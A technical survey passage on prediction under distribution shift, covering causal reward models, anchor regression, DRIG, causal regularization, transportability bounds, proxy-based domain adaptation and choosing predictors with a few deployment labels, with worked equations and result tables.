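Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two others that learn their own features, GoalRM and InfoRM. On mathematics datasets unlike the training data, CausalRM picked the better answer 85.6% of the time, and the ordinary model was next best at 83.0%. Language models trained with CausalRM's rewards solved 89.6% of the problems, compared with 88.5% for GoalRM and 83.1% for the ordinary model.

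CausalRM's scores varied less with length than those of two methods that were given the attribute to ignore. When preferred answers were grouped by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average scores was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, an earlier method that scores length and quality separately.

The experiment on sycophantic phrasing added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both kinds in the test data. CausalRM chose the preferred answer in 70.6% of cases, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty and 59.2% for the ordinary reward model. The phrase is a stock opening rather than agreement with a user's mistake, so the experiment is more a test of ignoring a superficial cue than of resisting flattery.

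It is not obvious why the method should separate causes from spurious cues. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the second network can use it, so training should push length out of the non-causal part just as it pushes out quality. Training would then favor keeping length in the causal part. Still, the second network did help in these tests, since removing it made the scores more sensitive to length, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

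Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is recoverable, up to a reversible transformation, if the data vary enough and certain invariance and sufficiency conditions hold. They acknowledge that recovering true causal mechanisms from preference data alone remains an open problem in general. A developer who suspects that a particular attribute affects scores can still test this directly by editing that attribute in answers and checking whether their scores change.

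## Protecting against changes of limited size

The methods described so far mostly either use an unstable input or drop it. Dropping it is right if its mechanism can change without limit, but many real changes are limited. A blood test may drift by a few units when a laboratory changes supplier, but it is unlikely to start returning arbitrary numbers. A developer who knows roughly how far the test can drift does best by giving it some weight, though less than ordinary training would.

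### How much weight to give an unstable input

In the pollutant example, exposure X₁ causes disease severity Y, which raises a blood marker X₂. Suppose every reading of the marker at deployment is off by a constant d:

Y = X₁ + ε  and  X₂ = Y + η + d

Both noise terms have variance 1. A predictor can start from exposure and move some fraction w of the way towards the marker:

prediction = X₁ + w(X₂ − X₁)

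The causal predictor has w = 0. Ordinary training on data without the shift gives w = ½. For any w, the mean squared error at deployment is

(1 − w)² + w² + w²d²

This is smallest at w = 1/(2 + d²), where it equals (1 + d²)/(2 + d²).

| Shift d | Best weight w | Error at that weight | Ordinary predictor | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
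| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 6.75 | 1 |

The ordinary predictor is worse than the causal one once d² exceeds 2, or d exceeds about 1.4, the limit given in the first section. The best weight never reaches zero, but for large shifts the causal predictor is almost as good as the predictor that uses the best weight.

A developer who knew d exactly would subtract it from the readings, but more often the developer knows at most a bound D on its size. The error grows with the size of the shift, so it is largest at a shift of D, and the weight that minimizes this worst-case error is 1/(2 + D²). With D = 2, the resulting predictor has an error of 0.72 when nothing has shifted and 0.83 at worst. Without a shift, its error is 0.22 higher than that of ordinary training, while the causal predictor's is 0.50 higher.

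The bound can also be somewhat too low without much harm, because the compromise stays more accurate than the causal predictor until d² exceeds 2 + 2D². For D = 2, that threshold is a shift of about 3.2.

### Anchor regression

In practice, the developer must also find out which variables drift and how the drift spreads to the others. One general approach, distributionally robust optimisation, does not need this information. It minimises the worst error over all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) object in *Causality-oriented robustness* that this ignores the direction of the change. A distance large enough to cover a big drift in one input also covers many changes that will never happen, which makes the predictor too conservative.

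In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) learn the directions of change from the training data. Their method needs a recorded variable, the anchor, that shifts the system from outside, such as the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. The anchor may affect any variable, including the target and hidden confounders, but none of them may affect the anchor. The developer needs the anchor's value only during training.

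Write A for the anchor and r = Y − b·X for the error of a linear predictor with coefficients b. Let P_A(r) be the part of r that a linear regression on A explains. If A labels environments and all variables have mean zero overall, P_A(r) is the average error in each environment. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

E[(r − P_A(r))²] + γ · E[(P_A(r))²]

Suppose the training data for the pollutant example come in two equally large batches. The marker reads one unit too high in one and one unit too low in the other, so X₂ = Y + η + A with A equal to +1 or −1. The part of the error that the anchor explains is −wA, and the objective becomes

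(1 − w)² + w² + γw²

This is the earlier formula with γ in place of d². Its solution, w = 1/(2 + γ), is therefore the best weight for a shift of size √γ, even though the shifts in the training data only had size 1.

Three settings of γ give familiar methods:

- At γ = 0, differences between batches don't count. The result is the same as subtracting the effect of the anchor from the inputs and the target before running a regression. Here w is ½.
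- At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares on the pooled data. Here w is ⅓.
- As γ goes to infinity, the method removes any error that the anchor explains, if it can. It then matches instrumental-variable regression, which recovers the causal effect if the anchor affects the target only through the inputs. Here w goes to 0.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the link to worst-case error holds for linear systems in general. In training, each variable is a linear function of the others plus noise plus a term from the anchor, and the vector of these anchor terms is MA, where M is a fixed matrix. At deployment, a shift v takes the place of MA. The objective equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts that satisfy

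vvᵀ ≼ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ≼ means that, in every direction, the square of the shift is at most γ times the mean square of the shifts the anchor caused in training. The protection therefore covers shifts up to √γ times as large as these, but only in directions in which the anchor moved the system.

To fit the model, the developer takes the part of each variable that the anchor explains, multiplies it by √γ, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs least squares on the result.

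### Choosing the strength of protection

Sometimes the developer can set γ from knowledge of the problem. If future shifts could be twice as large as those between the training hospitals, γ should be 4. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also give a rule for normally distributed data, based on how the average squared error varies with the anchor's value. Setting γ to 3.84 minimizes the 95th percentile of this error.

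For real data they recommend cross-validation instead. The developer holds out whole environments, fits the model with several values of γ, and keeps the value with the lowest error at a high percentile of the held-out environments, such as the 90th. Splitting the data at random would not test the model on new environments, because every environment would appear in both parts. The procedure assumes that future environments will differ from the training ones in much the same way as the training ones differ from each other.

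They tried this on the bike-rental data from the earlier test of graph surgery, with the day as the anchor and weather as the inputs. A γ of about 2 minimized the 90th percentile of daily error, reducing it by 10% compared with least squares. For the 5th percentile, the best γ was about 0.35, so protecting against bad days slightly increased the error on good ones. The 10% figure is probably optimistic, because they chose γ using the same held-out blocks they used to measure the gain. In the seasonal comparison by Subbaswamy and colleagues, anchor regression beat least squares by only about 1% on average.

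### Shifts outside the protected set

Another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows what happens when the guess about future shifts is wrong. One can read it as a problem about genes. An unrecorded gene H regulates both X and Y, and the experimental batch A, again +1 or −1, shifts X:

X = A + H + noise  and  Y = X + 2H + noise

H and all the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but least squares gives 1.67 because X also carries information about H. The errors under different shifts in X are as follows.

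| γ | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Infinite (causal) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the method guards against shifts of up to about 2.2. For larger shifts, the predictor's error keeps growing with the square of the shift, but there is no sudden failure, and the predictor remains better than the causal one up to a shift of about 3.5.

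A shift of a different kind from those in training is more dangerous, because more protection can then make the predictions worse. Suppose the batches moved X in training, but H shifts by 2 at deployment. The error is then 10.3 for least squares, 15.8 for γ = 5, and 21 for the causal coefficient. Guarding against shifts in X means relying less on X as a sign of H, but predicting well now requires that information about H. If the batches had moved H instead of X in training, anchor regression with γ = 5 would have given a coefficient of 2.71 and an error of 4.3. Rothenhäusler and colleagues find that in this second setting the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every size of shift.

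No value of γ protects against a change in how the blood marker responds to disease, because such a change is not a shift. For example, a new assay might make the marker fall as the disease gets worse. In the pollutant example with γ = 5, the largest error over the protected shifts is 0.86, but with the reversed assay and an exposure variance of 1, the error is 1.41.

### Changes in variance

Anchor regression also gives no more protection than least squares when environments differ only in a variable's variance. Suppose the marker is accurate on average in both batches but has extra noise with variance 2 in the second. The average error is then zero in both batches whatever the weight, so the anchor explains none of the error, and the method returns the least-squares weight of ⅓ for every γ.

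Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which Shen and colleagues introduced, uses this kind of difference too. It compares the whole mean squared error Rₑ in each environment with the error R₀ in a reference environment, and minimises

R₀ + γ · Σₑ ωₑ(Rₑ − R₀)

The weights ωₑ add up to 1 and are equal by default. The method is least squares on the reference environment alone at γ = 0 and on the pooled data at γ = 1. In the example with the noisy marker, the second batch adds 2w² to the error, so with equal weights the objective is (1 − w)² + w² + γw². The solution is again w = 1/(2 + γ).

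DRIG does not always move the predictor towards the causal parents. Suppose the marker works equally well in both batches, but the disease varies more in the second batch for reasons unrelated to exposure, which adds 2 to the variance of ε. Exposure then explains less of the variation in disease, and the marker becomes more useful. The best weight on the marker is (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), or 0.86 at γ = 5. Risk extrapolation, the method that penalises unequal errors, also favours the marker when the target is noisier in some environments. Here that choice is right, provided future changes are of the same kind.

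Shen and colleagues prove that the DRIG objective equals the worst-case error over a set of disturbances. Their model is linear, and its noise may change between environments in any way. If S₀ is the matrix of mean squares and products of the noise in the reference environment, and Sₑ is the same matrix in environment e, the protected disturbances v satisfy

E[vvᵀ] ≼ S₀ + γ · Σₑ ωₑ(Sₑ − S₀)

With two environments, anchor regression protects against disturbances in at most two directions, however many inputs there are. DRIG can protect in every direction if all the variables fluctuated more in the second environment. Shen and colleagues compare DRIG with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the error in the worst training environment. That method has no setting for the strength of protection and can't protect against disturbances larger than those in training.

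In one example from the DRIG paper, there is a single input, and the input and target both have extra disturbances in the second environment. Suppose the mean squares of those disturbances are five times as large at deployment, which is twice as large as DRIG with γ = 5 guards against. DRIG then has an error of 1.10, compared with 1.30 for the causal coefficient and 1.32 for pooled least squares.

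The guarantee requires a reference environment in which the disturbances are no larger than in any other, although Shen and colleagues show that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. Such an environment is natural in a laboratory, where some cells receive no treatment, but no hospital is an untreated version of the others. Yang and colleagues, who combined DRIG with their synthetic environments, point out that the same objective can train a nonlinear predictor, but the worst-case result covers only linear ones. Without data from deployment, the choice of γ also depends on expert judgement.

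### Causal regularization without a reference environment

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops the reference environment and the linear causal model. Its method uses two training environments and the second moments of the data, meaning the average squares and products of the inputs and the target. The predictor is still linear, but its inputs can include nonlinear functions of the original variables.

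The starting point is the difference between a predictor's errors in the two environments. Minimising this difference directly may be impossible. If one input varies more in the first environment and another varies more in the second, suitable coefficients can make the difference as negative as one likes. Berarducci and colleagues instead find the coefficients β* at which the slope of the difference is zero. They then penalise the distance from β*, with more weight on directions in which the inputs' second moments differ more between the environments:

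½(R₁ + R₂) + (γ/2) · (β − β*)ᵀ G (β − β*)

R₁ and R₂ are the errors in the two environments. G is the difference between the inputs' second-moment matrices, with any negative eigenvalues made positive. When γ = 0, minimizing the objective is least squares with equal weight on each environment. As γ grows, the coefficients approach β*. The objective equals the worst-case error over all distributions whose second moments stay below a limit that grows with γ, whatever process produced them.

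Under such weak assumptions, β* need not be causal. In one of their simulations, the target has one cause and one effect among the inputs, and the second environment shifts the target and both inputs. The causal coefficients are 1 and 0, but the estimates for β* are 0.44 and −0.92. The effect gets most of the weight because it reflects shifts in the target that the cause does not. For β* to be causal, the target's average given its causes must stay the same across environments, and so must the average product of each input with the causal predictor's error.

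When those conditions hold, causal regularization can find causes that anchor regression misses. In another simulation, one environment shifted the first input and the other shifted the second. Causal regularization approached the correct coefficients, but anchor regression did not. With two environments, anchor regression can require only that the average error be the same in both, which is one equation for two unknown coefficients.

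Their way of choosing γ is less convincing. They pick the value with the smallest penalty on held-out data. Since β* has no penalty, this favours the largest γ that still gives reliable estimates. In both simulations with causal limits, it selected 30, the largest value they tried. Unlike the cross-validation for anchor regression, this method doesn't weigh everyday accuracy against protection.

The results on real data are mixed. Berarducci and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in human retinal cells. They trained on 11,485 unaltered cells and 1,120 cells in which one of four input genes had been altered, then tested on 417 other alterations. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments, mostly by small margins, while causal regularization was better by larger margins in a few. When they trained on 100 cells from each environment, least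 squares was better in 23% of the test environments.

They suggest that least squares was already accurate with plenty of data, since many of the test environments varied no more than the training data. With little data, its estimates were noisier, and some regularization helped. They did not compare the method with ordinary regularization, such as shrinking the coefficients towards zero, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using the differences between environments.

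They also used the laboratory light tunnel from the first section to test whether the method finds causes. In 521 of 1,378 pairs of environments, cross-validation set γ to zero, which gives least squares. In the rest, an average of 47.5% of the variables the method flagged were direct causes, compared with 44.0% for least squares.

### Limiting the kind of change instead of its size

All three methods take the size of the changes to guard against from the training environments and scale it by γ. Jalaldoust and colleagues instead limit which mechanisms can change. The developer marks these mechanisms in a selection diagram, and they can then change in any way.

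A quantity is transportable if the diagram and the training data determine its value at deployment. A predictor's error usually isn't transportable, but one can still look for the largest error it would have in any system that fits the diagram and the data. Jalaldoust and colleagues call the error partially transportable if the diagram and the data together put an upper limit on it. The best predictor is then the one with the lowest limit.

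The main example has ten yes-or-no causes. The target Y indicates whether an odd number are present, except that a hidden factor reverses the answer in 20% of cases. An input W records the hidden factor with occasional mistakes. Another input, Z, equals Y 90% of the time and W the rest. The mechanisms of the ten causes and of W differ between environments. The error rates are as follows.

| Inputs used | Training 1 | Training 2 | Deployment |
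|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z alone | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Ordinary training would favour the first predictor, which fails when W stops recording the hidden factor. The causal predictor is wrong 20% of the time in all three environments, because the causes contain no information about that factor. The third predictor uses no causes and does not have the lowest training error, yet it is nearly the best in each environment.

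Z isn't a stable predictor either, because how strongly it indicates Y depends on how W behaves and on how common Y is, and both can change. But we can use the training data to bound its error. Z is always right when W agrees with Y, and wrong in 10% of cases when W disagrees. Z's own mechanism has no mark, so these rates still hold at deployment. Even if W always disagreed with Y, the error would be 10%, half that of the causal predictor.

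The limit is usually harder to find. Suppose a yes-or-no input X affects a yes-or-no target Y, and a hidden factor affects both. Each case then belongs to one of four types, in which Y is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Any such process can be described by eight probabilities, one for each combination of a type and a value of X. The training data and the unmarked mechanisms restrict these probabilities, and one searches the allowed values for the largest error.

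Jalaldoust and colleagues describe a classifier that always predicts the opposite of X. Its error rate is about 10% in one training environment and 6% in the other. The deployment environment shares Y's mechanism with the first and X's mechanism with the second. Under the equations they use, the error rate at deployment would again be about 10%, but the calculated worst case is about 96%. In the first environment, X is usually 1 and Y is usually 0, so the data can't show whether Y reverses X or is usually 0 whatever X is. At deployment, X is usually 0, as in the second environment, so the classifier usually predicts 1. If Y is usually 0 there too, nearly all of its predictions will be wrong. The 96% upper limit is correct, but if their equations hold, a developer who rejected the classifier because of it would be giving up a good one.

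The number of types also grows extremely fast with the number of causes. A target with ten yes-or-no causes has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible types, so larger problems need the neural networks described earlier. If the search using these networks misses the worst case, the limit is too low.

Marking a mechanism also discards any knowledge of how much it can change. In the pollutant example, marking the blood marker would allow drifts of any size, so its best weight would again be zero. A developer who knows that the marker drifts by at most two units would do better with anchor regression.

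## Using proxies and a few labels from deployment

Causal methods are usually used to choose a predictor before deployment. But if a hidden confounder is distributed differently in the new environment, the relation between the recorded inputs and the target can change so much that no fixed choice of inputs works well. Data from deployment can help, even without labels. With a few labels, a developer can also choose between predictors that the training data can't distinguish.

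### When a hidden confounder shifts

Suppose pollution makes a lung disease worse. People in cities breathe more of it, but they also get better medical care. Nobody recorded how urban each patient's surroundings are. Write U for this hidden confounder, X for exposure and Y for severity:

X = 0.3U + noise  and  Y = X − 2U + noise

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) uses these equations in simulations, without the medical story. U averages −2 in one training environment (here, the rural region) and 2 in the other (the city). Let U have variance 1 within each environment, and let each noise term have variance 1 too.

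Within each region, one more unit of exposure is associated with 0.45 more units of severity. In the pooled data, it is associated with 1.07 fewer, so pollution appears to protect people. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because city patients are more exposed but less ill, and this difference between regions outweighs the trend within them.

The developer now deploys the model in a town where U averages 0 and in a larger city where it averages 4. The mean squared errors are as follows.

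| Inputs | Training regions | Town | Larger city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, pooled regression | 14.8 | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| Exposure, with its true causal effect | 21.0 | 5.0 | 69.0 |
| Exposure and its regional average | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Exposure and rent | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Exposure and U | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Knowing the true effect of exposure does not help much, because the worst-case result for causal parents requires all of them to be inputs, and U is missing. The regional average of exposure does better because it shows how urban a region is, and a developer can calculate it for a new region without knowing how ill anyone there is. Rent, which here equals U plus noise with variance 0.5, does better still because it also differs between patients in the same region. Rent has no effect on the disease, but it is a proxy for U, which means it is a recorded variable that carries information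 about an unrecorded one.

In this example, U affects both exposure and the disease, so when U changes, neither the distribution of Y given X nor that of X given Y has to be stable. A change in U would cause only covariate shift if U affected exposure alone, and only label shift if U affected the disease alone and the disease affected the input. The joint distribution of X and Y given U stays the same, but nobody observes U.

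The regional average is also risky. If a factory in the town raises everyone's exposure by one unit, severity rises by one unit, but the model treats the town as more urban and lowers its predictions by 5.7. Its error rises from 4.7 to 49. Testing on the two training regions can't detect this problem, because exposure differed between them only because of U.

### Why non-causal inputs can help

In an earlier study of 16 tabular tasks, models using all available inputs did better in new environments than models restricted to causes of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the extra inputs acting as proxies for hidden confounders.

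They support it with an identity from information theory. Let φ be the features a model uses, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment, and let I(A; B) measure how much information A and B carry about each other. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + [I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the target within an environment. The last term is the information the model's final step fails to use. Reddy and colleagues argue that the bracketed expression is zero when a shifting confounder affects both the inputs and the target, and one of them causes the other. In that case, a developer should learn relations specific to each environment.

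The identity is correct, but the bracket is not zero in general. The proof combines two inequalities, one implying that the bracket is at most zero and the other that it is at least zero. Reddy and colleagues justify both by the paths that conditioning opens or closes, but this doesn't determine how much information flows along them. For example, if the region almost determined both exposure and severity, exposure would predict severity well in the pooled data but poorly within a region, so the bracket would be large. The pollution example shows that the case for proxies doesn't depend on this step.

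In their simulations, Reddy and colleagues added up to 20 proxies, each equal to 0.1U plus noise. The error in the new environments fell as they added more proxies, and also when they used a single proxy and reduced the standard deviation of its noise from 2 to 0. In nonlinear versions with little overlap between the training and test values of U, summary statistics of the environment helped neural networks and boosted decision trees, but proxies helped more.

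The real data came from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular prediction tasks such as whether a household receives food stamps. Following the earlier study, they divided the inputs into clear causes, inputs that are arguably causes, and the rest. These are the average accuracies in new environments, in per cent:

| Method | Clear causes | Clear and arguable causes | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
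| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For every method except IRM, nearly all the improvement came from the arguable causes. Adding the remaining inputs raised the accuracy of boosted trees by only 0.3 points and lowered it for three of the other methods. Many of the arguable causes may be real causes that the strict list left out, so these results are weak evidence that non-causal proxies help.

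The methods in this table used randomly chosen settings. After tuning on five datasets, the ordinary network averaged 80.9% accuracy in new environments, group distributionally robust optimisation 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. IRM's low average partly reflects unstable training. Its accuracy on the diabetes dataset had a standard deviation of 32 points across runs.

Reddy and colleagues also take the shifts they measured in eight datasets as a sign of hidden confounding. The distributions of X, of Y, of X given Y and of Y given X all differed between environments. Other changes, such as a state revising its food stamp rules, could also cause these differences. Some of the measurements are also impossible, because a yes-or-no target can carry at most 1 bit of information, but the estimated information between target and environment given the inputs is between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the datasets.

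### When the proxy itself changes

A proxy helps only while its relation to the confounder holds. If rent control lowers every rent in the town by 2 units, the error of the predictor that uses rent rises from 2.6 to 14.8, about twice the error of the pooled regression on exposure alone. The two predictors have the same error when rents fall by about 1.2 units.

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations with one unrecorded cause, a noisy proxy for it and one recorded cause. Each model trained on 100 observations from each of 20 environments. The model with the proxy was always better when either cause was disturbed, but the model without it was better when the proxy was disturbed heavily enough. When the unrecorded cause shifted, no set of recorded inputs was stable, so a search for stable inputs would not have shown whether to include the proxy.

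### Adapting with unlabelled data

In the pollution example, the developer adds the proxy to the inputs. The developer can instead use the proxy to find out how the confounder's distribution has changed, then adjust the predictions to match. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) does this with unlabelled deployment data. It builds on proximal causal learning, which estimates causal effects from proxies of hidden confounders.

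A small example shows why this can work without anyone estimating the confounder. Consider patients who have the same recorded inputs but may or may not smoke. Smokers have a 30% risk of a disease and other patients 5%. Dentists record stained teeth in 70% of smokers and 20% of others. Two training hospitals have different shares of smokers:

| Hospital | Smokers (unrecorded) | Stained teeth | Disease |
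|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| New | 80% | 60% | ? |

Between hospitals A and B, stained teeth rise by 20 percentage points and disease by 10. The developer can therefore fit

risk = −0.05 + 0.5 × (share with stained teeth)

and predict a 25% risk at the new hospital. This is correct, since 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. The developer never needed to know how many patients smoke, or even that smoking was the confounder.

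The calculation assumes that smoking affects the disease in the same way at every hospital. It also assumes that the proportion of smokers with recorded stained teeth is the same at every hospital, and likewise for non-smokers. Finally, once smoking and the other inputs are known, stained teeth must provide no further information about the disease. If dentists at the new hospital were more thorough, 60% of patients could have recorded stains even if far fewer patients smoked, and the 25% estimate would be too high. Unlabelled data might not reveal the error.

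The proxy must also distinguish the confounder's values, a condition called completeness. If stained teeth were equally common in smokers and non-smokers, their frequency would carry no information about smoking. A yes-or-no proxy generally can't separate three groups, such as non-smokers, light smokers and heavy smokers.

Tsai and colleagues cover two settings. In one, the training data come from several environments with different distributions of the confounder, as in this example. In the other, the developer also records a "concept" variable through which the inputs are related to the target. In both, they estimate the adjustment in two stages with kernel methods, which can fit curves of many shapes. They report that their approach performs better than other methods, including ones that try to recover the confounder explicitly.

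*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) relaxes the completeness condition. It groups confounder values that produce the same proxy distribution, treats each environment as a mixture of these groups, and requires a rank condition across environments instead of completeness. The method had lower errors than earlier methods on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, but these tests don't show how often real proxies meet the rank condition.

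Some methods also require every confounder value found at deployment to have occurred in training. Reddy and colleagues point out that this is true of a method by Prashant and colleagues, which trains a separate expert model for each value. The requirement doesn't apply to the pollution example, but only because its equations are linear, so the relation learned in two regions extends to a more urban one.

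### Choosing among candidate sets with a few labels

A few labelled cases from deployment allow a more direct check, because the developer can measure which predictor works there. Kostin and colleagues study how many labels this takes. They turn their skin-cancer example, in which one symptom shifts and another might, into a simple model with two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise,  X₃ = Y + noise,  X₄ = Y + noise

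Every variable's own noise has variance 1. At deployment, the averages of X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra shift t, while X₄ works as before. Predictors fitted to unlimited training data then have these mean squared errors:

| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 27.00 |
| X₁, X₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
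| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.11 |

The set X₁, X₂, X₄ is this problem's stable blanket, but using all four inputs is better when t is below about 1.2. A developer who has a perfect causal graph but doesn't know the size of the shift therefore has two reasonable sets of inputs to choose from.

The list gets longer when we know less. If two training environments differ only in X₁, all eight sets that contain X₁ pass a stability test. Invariant causal prediction intersects these sets and returns X₁ alone, the worst choice in the table. IRM, REx and group distributionally robust optimisation all return the predictor that uses all four inputs. If we keep the whole list, it still includes the best stable set, which we can then identify with labels from deployment.

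The procedure fits a linear predictor for each candidate set on the plentiful training data and splits the deployment labels in half. It then takes two steps.

1. Train an ordinary linear model on the first half of the labels. Reject every candidate whose predictions differ from this model's by more than its likely estimation error. If no candidate survives, use the model trained on the labels.
2. On the second half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average that favours those with lower errors. Reject any candidate whose predictions are too far from the average, recompute the average and repeat. If a round rejects nobody, return the average. If it rejects everybody, return the candidate closest to the average.

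The first step guards against negative transfer, in which using the training data makes predictions worse than ignoring them would. If every candidate performs badly in deployment, the labels should show this, and the procedure falls back on a model that ignores the training data.

### How many labels are enough

Kostin and colleagues measure excess error, the amount by which a predictor's mean squared error exceeds that of the best linear predictor for deployment. With n deployment labels and d inputs, they prove that the procedure's excess error is, with probability at least 1 − α, no larger than the smaller of

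C · (d + log(1/α)) / n  and  ε* + Δ_max + 3r

The first expression is the usual error rate for a linear model trained on the deployment labels alone, up to a constant C. In the second expression, ε* is the best candidate's excess error and r comes from having limited training data. Δ_max is the largest gap in error between the best candidate and another candidate that the procedure may fail to reject.

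Assume that training data are abundant and the best candidate is either nearly optimal or much better than its rivals. Labels can then separate the best candidate from the others if every gap, or margin, is at least of order

log(number of candidates) / (number of labels)

Ignoring constants, this gives the following label counts. The last two columns are for the simpler method of picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labels. The general guarantee for that method uses the square root of this ratio.

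| Candidates | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.01 | Simple choice, 0.1 | Simple choice, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 69 | 69 | 6,900 |
| 8 | 21 | 208 | 208 | 20,800 |
| 512 | 62 | 624 | 624 | 62,400 |

The actual label counts could be several times larger, because the constants depend on how noisy the data are and how strongly the inputs are correlated. The theorem also requires a minimum number of labels that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs. Still, the table shows that a margin ten times smaller requires ten times as many labels, while going from 8 candidates to 512 only triples the number.

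Averaging makes the faster rate possible because the average of two predictors has a squared error below the mean of their squared errors, by a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions. If two candidates look about equally good but disagree, averaging them is therefore safer than guessing which is better.

This helps most when the developer wants high accuracy. Ignoring constants, an ordinary linear model with d inputs needs about d/ε labels to reach an excess error of ε, or about 1,000 labels for ten inputs and an excess error of 0.01. If the list contains a good enough candidate and the margins are large, the number of labels needed depends on the number of inputs but not on ε.

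Kostin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed with two candidates, even with unlimited training data. If the number of labels is below some constant divided by the margin Δ, any method that must choose one candidate will, for some problems, choose the worse one with at least a fixed probability. With that few labels, methods that can combine candidates will, for some problems, have an excess error of at least Δ/8 with at least a fixed probability. So any algorithm needs at least about 1/Δ labels in the worst case. It is not known whether the extra factor for a long list of candidates is also necessary.

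The bound matters less when the margin is small, because choosing the wrong candidate adds little error. If two predictors differ in error by 0.001, a developer with 50 labels can't reliably tell which is better, but can use either.

### Why large shifts make the choice easier

In the skin-cancer model, the margin between the stable blanket and the predictor with all four inputs is |t²/9 − 1/6|, which is 0.28 when t is 2 and 2.6 when t is 5. Kostin and colleagues prove a similar result for linear causal models without hidden confounders, whenever deployment adds a shift to some of the inputs. Apart from rare coincidences, the error of every unstable set grows with t², while the error of every stable set stays the same. About log(number of candidates)/t² labels are therefore enough to reject the unstable sets, provided the minimum number of labels is available.

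Choosing the best of the stable sets doesn't get easier, because the margin between the two causes alone and the stable blanket is 0.5 at every t. If there are too few labels to show which of these two sets predicts better, the developer is still protected from the shift but may lose some accuracy.

In simulations with 4 and 8 deployment labels, the procedure performed about as well as the predictor with all inputs at small shifts, and about as well as the stable blanket at large shifts. At medium shifts with 4 labels, it did worse than the stable blanket because it couldn't reliably reject unstable candidates. Longer candidate lists made this worse, so causal knowledge helped by shortening the list. With 8 labels, this shortfall was much smaller.

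But causal knowledge can't always shorten the list. Kostin and colleagues construct a problem in which the developer knows the whole graph and which mechanisms shift, yet every subset of the inputs is the best choice for some deployment environment.

### Tests on real data

In one test, the task was to predict a light sensor's reading in the laboratory light tunnel. The developer had 10,000 measurements from each of three environments, and the candidates were all the sets of inputs that passed the stability test of invariant causal prediction. The deployment data came from a new intervention that caused a strong shift. Ordinary training on the pooled data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then by a model using the inputs that invariant causal prediction returned. The two-step procedure had a low error with few labels, and as the number of labels grew, it began to outperform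 picking the candidate with the lowest error.

Another test used images from inside the tunnel to predict the brightness of its lamps. The 21 candidates were linear models on features from CLIP, a pretrained image network. They came from applying ordinary training, IRM and group distributionally robust optimisation to every combination of three training environments. When trained on all three environments, the methods produced nearly the same model, which had a high error at deployment. The two-step procedure did about as well as the best candidate or a model trained only on the deployment labels, whichever was better. Picking the candidate with the lowest error was sometimes worse than using the labels alone. The results are averages over only five runs, and the theorems don't cover some of the candidates.

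In a harder test, Kostin and colleagues predicted one gene's activity from nine others, using 5 to 60 deployment labels. Because unrecorded genes heavily confounded the data, no set of inputs passed the stability test, so they used all 512 subsets as candidates. Any gain over ordinary methods would therefore come from the selection procedure, not causal knowledge. They also chose the deployment environment with the largest shift, where their theory predicts that selection is easiest.

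In all three tests, the procedure's rejection thresholds were based on the estimated noise in the deployment data. These thresholds worked best in practice, but they may be too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

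## Testing causal methods against ordinary training

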